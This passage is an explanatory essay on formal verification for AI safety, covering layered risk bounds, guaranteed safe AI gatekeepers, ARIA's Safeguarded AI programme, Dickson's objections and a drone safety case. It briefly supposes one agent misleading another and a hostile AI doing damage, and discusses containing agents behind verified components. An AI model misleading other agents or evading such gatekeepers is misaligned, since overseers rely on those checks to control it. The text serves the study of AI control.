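Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula meant to improve on 0.85 by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The formula is wrong because its lower bound can exceed the true probability. If all three layers fail on the same 5% of tasks, each pair fails together with probability 0.05, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.85 + 0.15 = 1, while the true probability is 0.95. Adding back only two thirds of the sum of the pairwise probabilities gives a valid bound, which in this case equals 0.95.

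The bound from a supermartingale certificate can be added to the other layers' failure rates without any assumption about how the failures depend on each other. The score is frozen as soon as the system leaves the safe set or an earlier layer's guarantee fails. The certificate then bounds the chance that the functional layer is the first to fail, and the sum bounds the chance that any layer fails.

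Each layer covers a different kind of failure, so no layer can compensate for another. Replacing a 0.95 controller with one as reliable as the original drone, whose certified risk was 8 in a million, would raise the overall figure only from 0.857 to 0.9025. For 99% overall, each of three equally reliable layers can fail on at most about 1 task in 300. A certified controller can meet that limit fairly easily, but it is very demanding for a language model interpreting a caregiver's instructions.

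The authors describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. Estimating the layers' probabilities from runs in which each step depends on the last is still an open problem. Errors in these estimates affect the total, which falls from 0.857 to 0.821 if the middle layer's rate is actually 0.91. If several layers use the same language model, they may fail together, and changing the model means measuring everything again.

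A second problem is that an ordinary contract guarantees nothing if an assumption is even slightly false. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which nobody has. They also leave open the case of several agents, where one agent can mislead another without giving any instruction that looks harmful on its own.

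### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious version of the proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* uses the world model to check each output against the specification. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, because only outputs that pass the check reach the world.

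Ammann stresses that the world model can be imprecise as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps much more. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still support a proof. For the drone, overapproximating would mean certifying against every plausible distribution of gusts. The specification may also be narrow, covering only the states to avoid in one application rather than human values as a whole.

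ARIA, the agency that has funded work on supermartingale certificates, pursues this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

*Safeguarded AI* presented the second thesis, by Ammann, in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models and proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The thesis cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood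 sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The new tools should still handle reach-avoid supermartingales, among other certificates, and store each certificate with the model it depends on.

### Dickson's objections

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which mainly argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had proved nothing about the parachute or the atmosphere. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software might have reduced the failure rate to roughly 40%.

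The AI threats that people worry about most are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The starting conditions are also out of reach, since mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't clear whose mind to model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says the biology is far beyond present science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

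Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not with modelling the world, at least until superintelligence arrived. The first half of that forecast has come true, since AI now writes and checks very large proofs, but proving theorems faster doesn't help anyone estimate how often gusts of 1.5 metres occur.

Dickson wrongly claims that the advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that their specifications can include probabilities, as a supermartingale bound does. Ammann adds that Dickson confuses precision with soundness by demanding exact simulation. To rule out infection by a virus, for example, one could reject every sequence whose proteins might help the virus enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

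In Ammann's example, checking for cell entry is far easier than predicting an illness, though Ammann acknowledges that it is still beyond current capabilities. But it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had already named another, the direct insertion of a sequence into a person's DNA. An overapproximation is sound only for the harms that somebody thought to include. In the discussion below Ammann's post, one of the approach's advocates proposed a simpler gatekeeper, which would make a DNA synthesiser refuse anything not on a list approved by a safety board. This check requires no biological modelling, because people have judged the sequences beforehand.

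### Can useful work stay where the models are?

Ammann and Dickson agree more than their exchange suggests, since both accept that a guarantee is about a model and neither expects one for a chatbot. Ammann thinks the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do.

Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much of what matters lies inside those areas. Dickson holds that all the most serious threats eventually involve an AI interacting with people and complex surroundings, so guarantees will be missing where they are needed most. Ammann replies that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage, and that securing software, power and water would limit the damage a hostile AI could do elsewhere. One reader of Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be formally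 verified in this way. Another complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important.

The fraction of actions that a certificate covers strongly affects the total risk. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. The chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. If 900 of the actions go through a certified component that lowers their risk to one in a million each, the total falls to 9.6%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other 100 actions, so certifying 50 more of them would nearly halve the total, while better certificates for the 900 would hardly reduce it.

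The fraction also depends on what people want from an agent. A grid operator may be content with a system that can only adjust generators within proven limits. Someone who buys a general assistant wants it to read email, negotiate and browse, and a competitor without the restrictions will offer that. ARIA's change of aim is consistent with this, since the programme still expects verified components to be valuable but no longer relies on the world agreeing to confine powerful AI to them. On present evidence, certified parts can protect important systems from AI agents, as Ammann says, but they leave most of what a general agent does without a guarantee, as Dickson says.

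### What a bound adds to a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The safety case for the drone that takes orders from a language agent would need at least the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Under the stated model, the drone touches a wall within 1,000 steps with probability below 1% | The certificate and a checked proof |
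| Gusts and motors behave as the model assumes | Flight records and wind measurements |
| The agent can't reach the motors except through the limiting program | Verified software and attempts to break in |
| The drone in service runs the software that the proof describes | Signed software and inspection |
| Avoiding the walls is enough for this use | The judgement of the people responsible |

The certificate supports the first row better than any feasible amount of testing could, because it covers every sequence of commands the agent might send. It also makes clear exactly what must be shown for the other rows. A reviewer who doubts the result can ask for the wind measurements instead of arguing about whether the agent seems trustworthy.

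The fourth row is harder than it looks because, as Dickson points out, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, and a customer of an online chatbot can't tell at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Two years after Dickson's post, ARIA's second thesis lists the problem as open and gives the example of a regulator deciding whether to accept a vendor's safety case.

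The case should also include monitoring, because the guarantee depends on the second row and a monitor can show when that row is no longer true. This answers a reader of Ammann's post who objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. If the gusts grow stronger than the model allows, the operator should land the drone, even though it hasn't touched a wall.

Doubt about the other rows limits how much the first can strengthen the safety case. Suppose the engineers believe there is a 2% chance that one of their assumptions is false, and can't say what would happen if it were. With a certified bound of 0.9%, the case supports a total risk of at most about 2.9%. Improving the certified bound to one in a billion would still leave the total bound at about 2%, so the engineers' time would be better spent measuring gusts.
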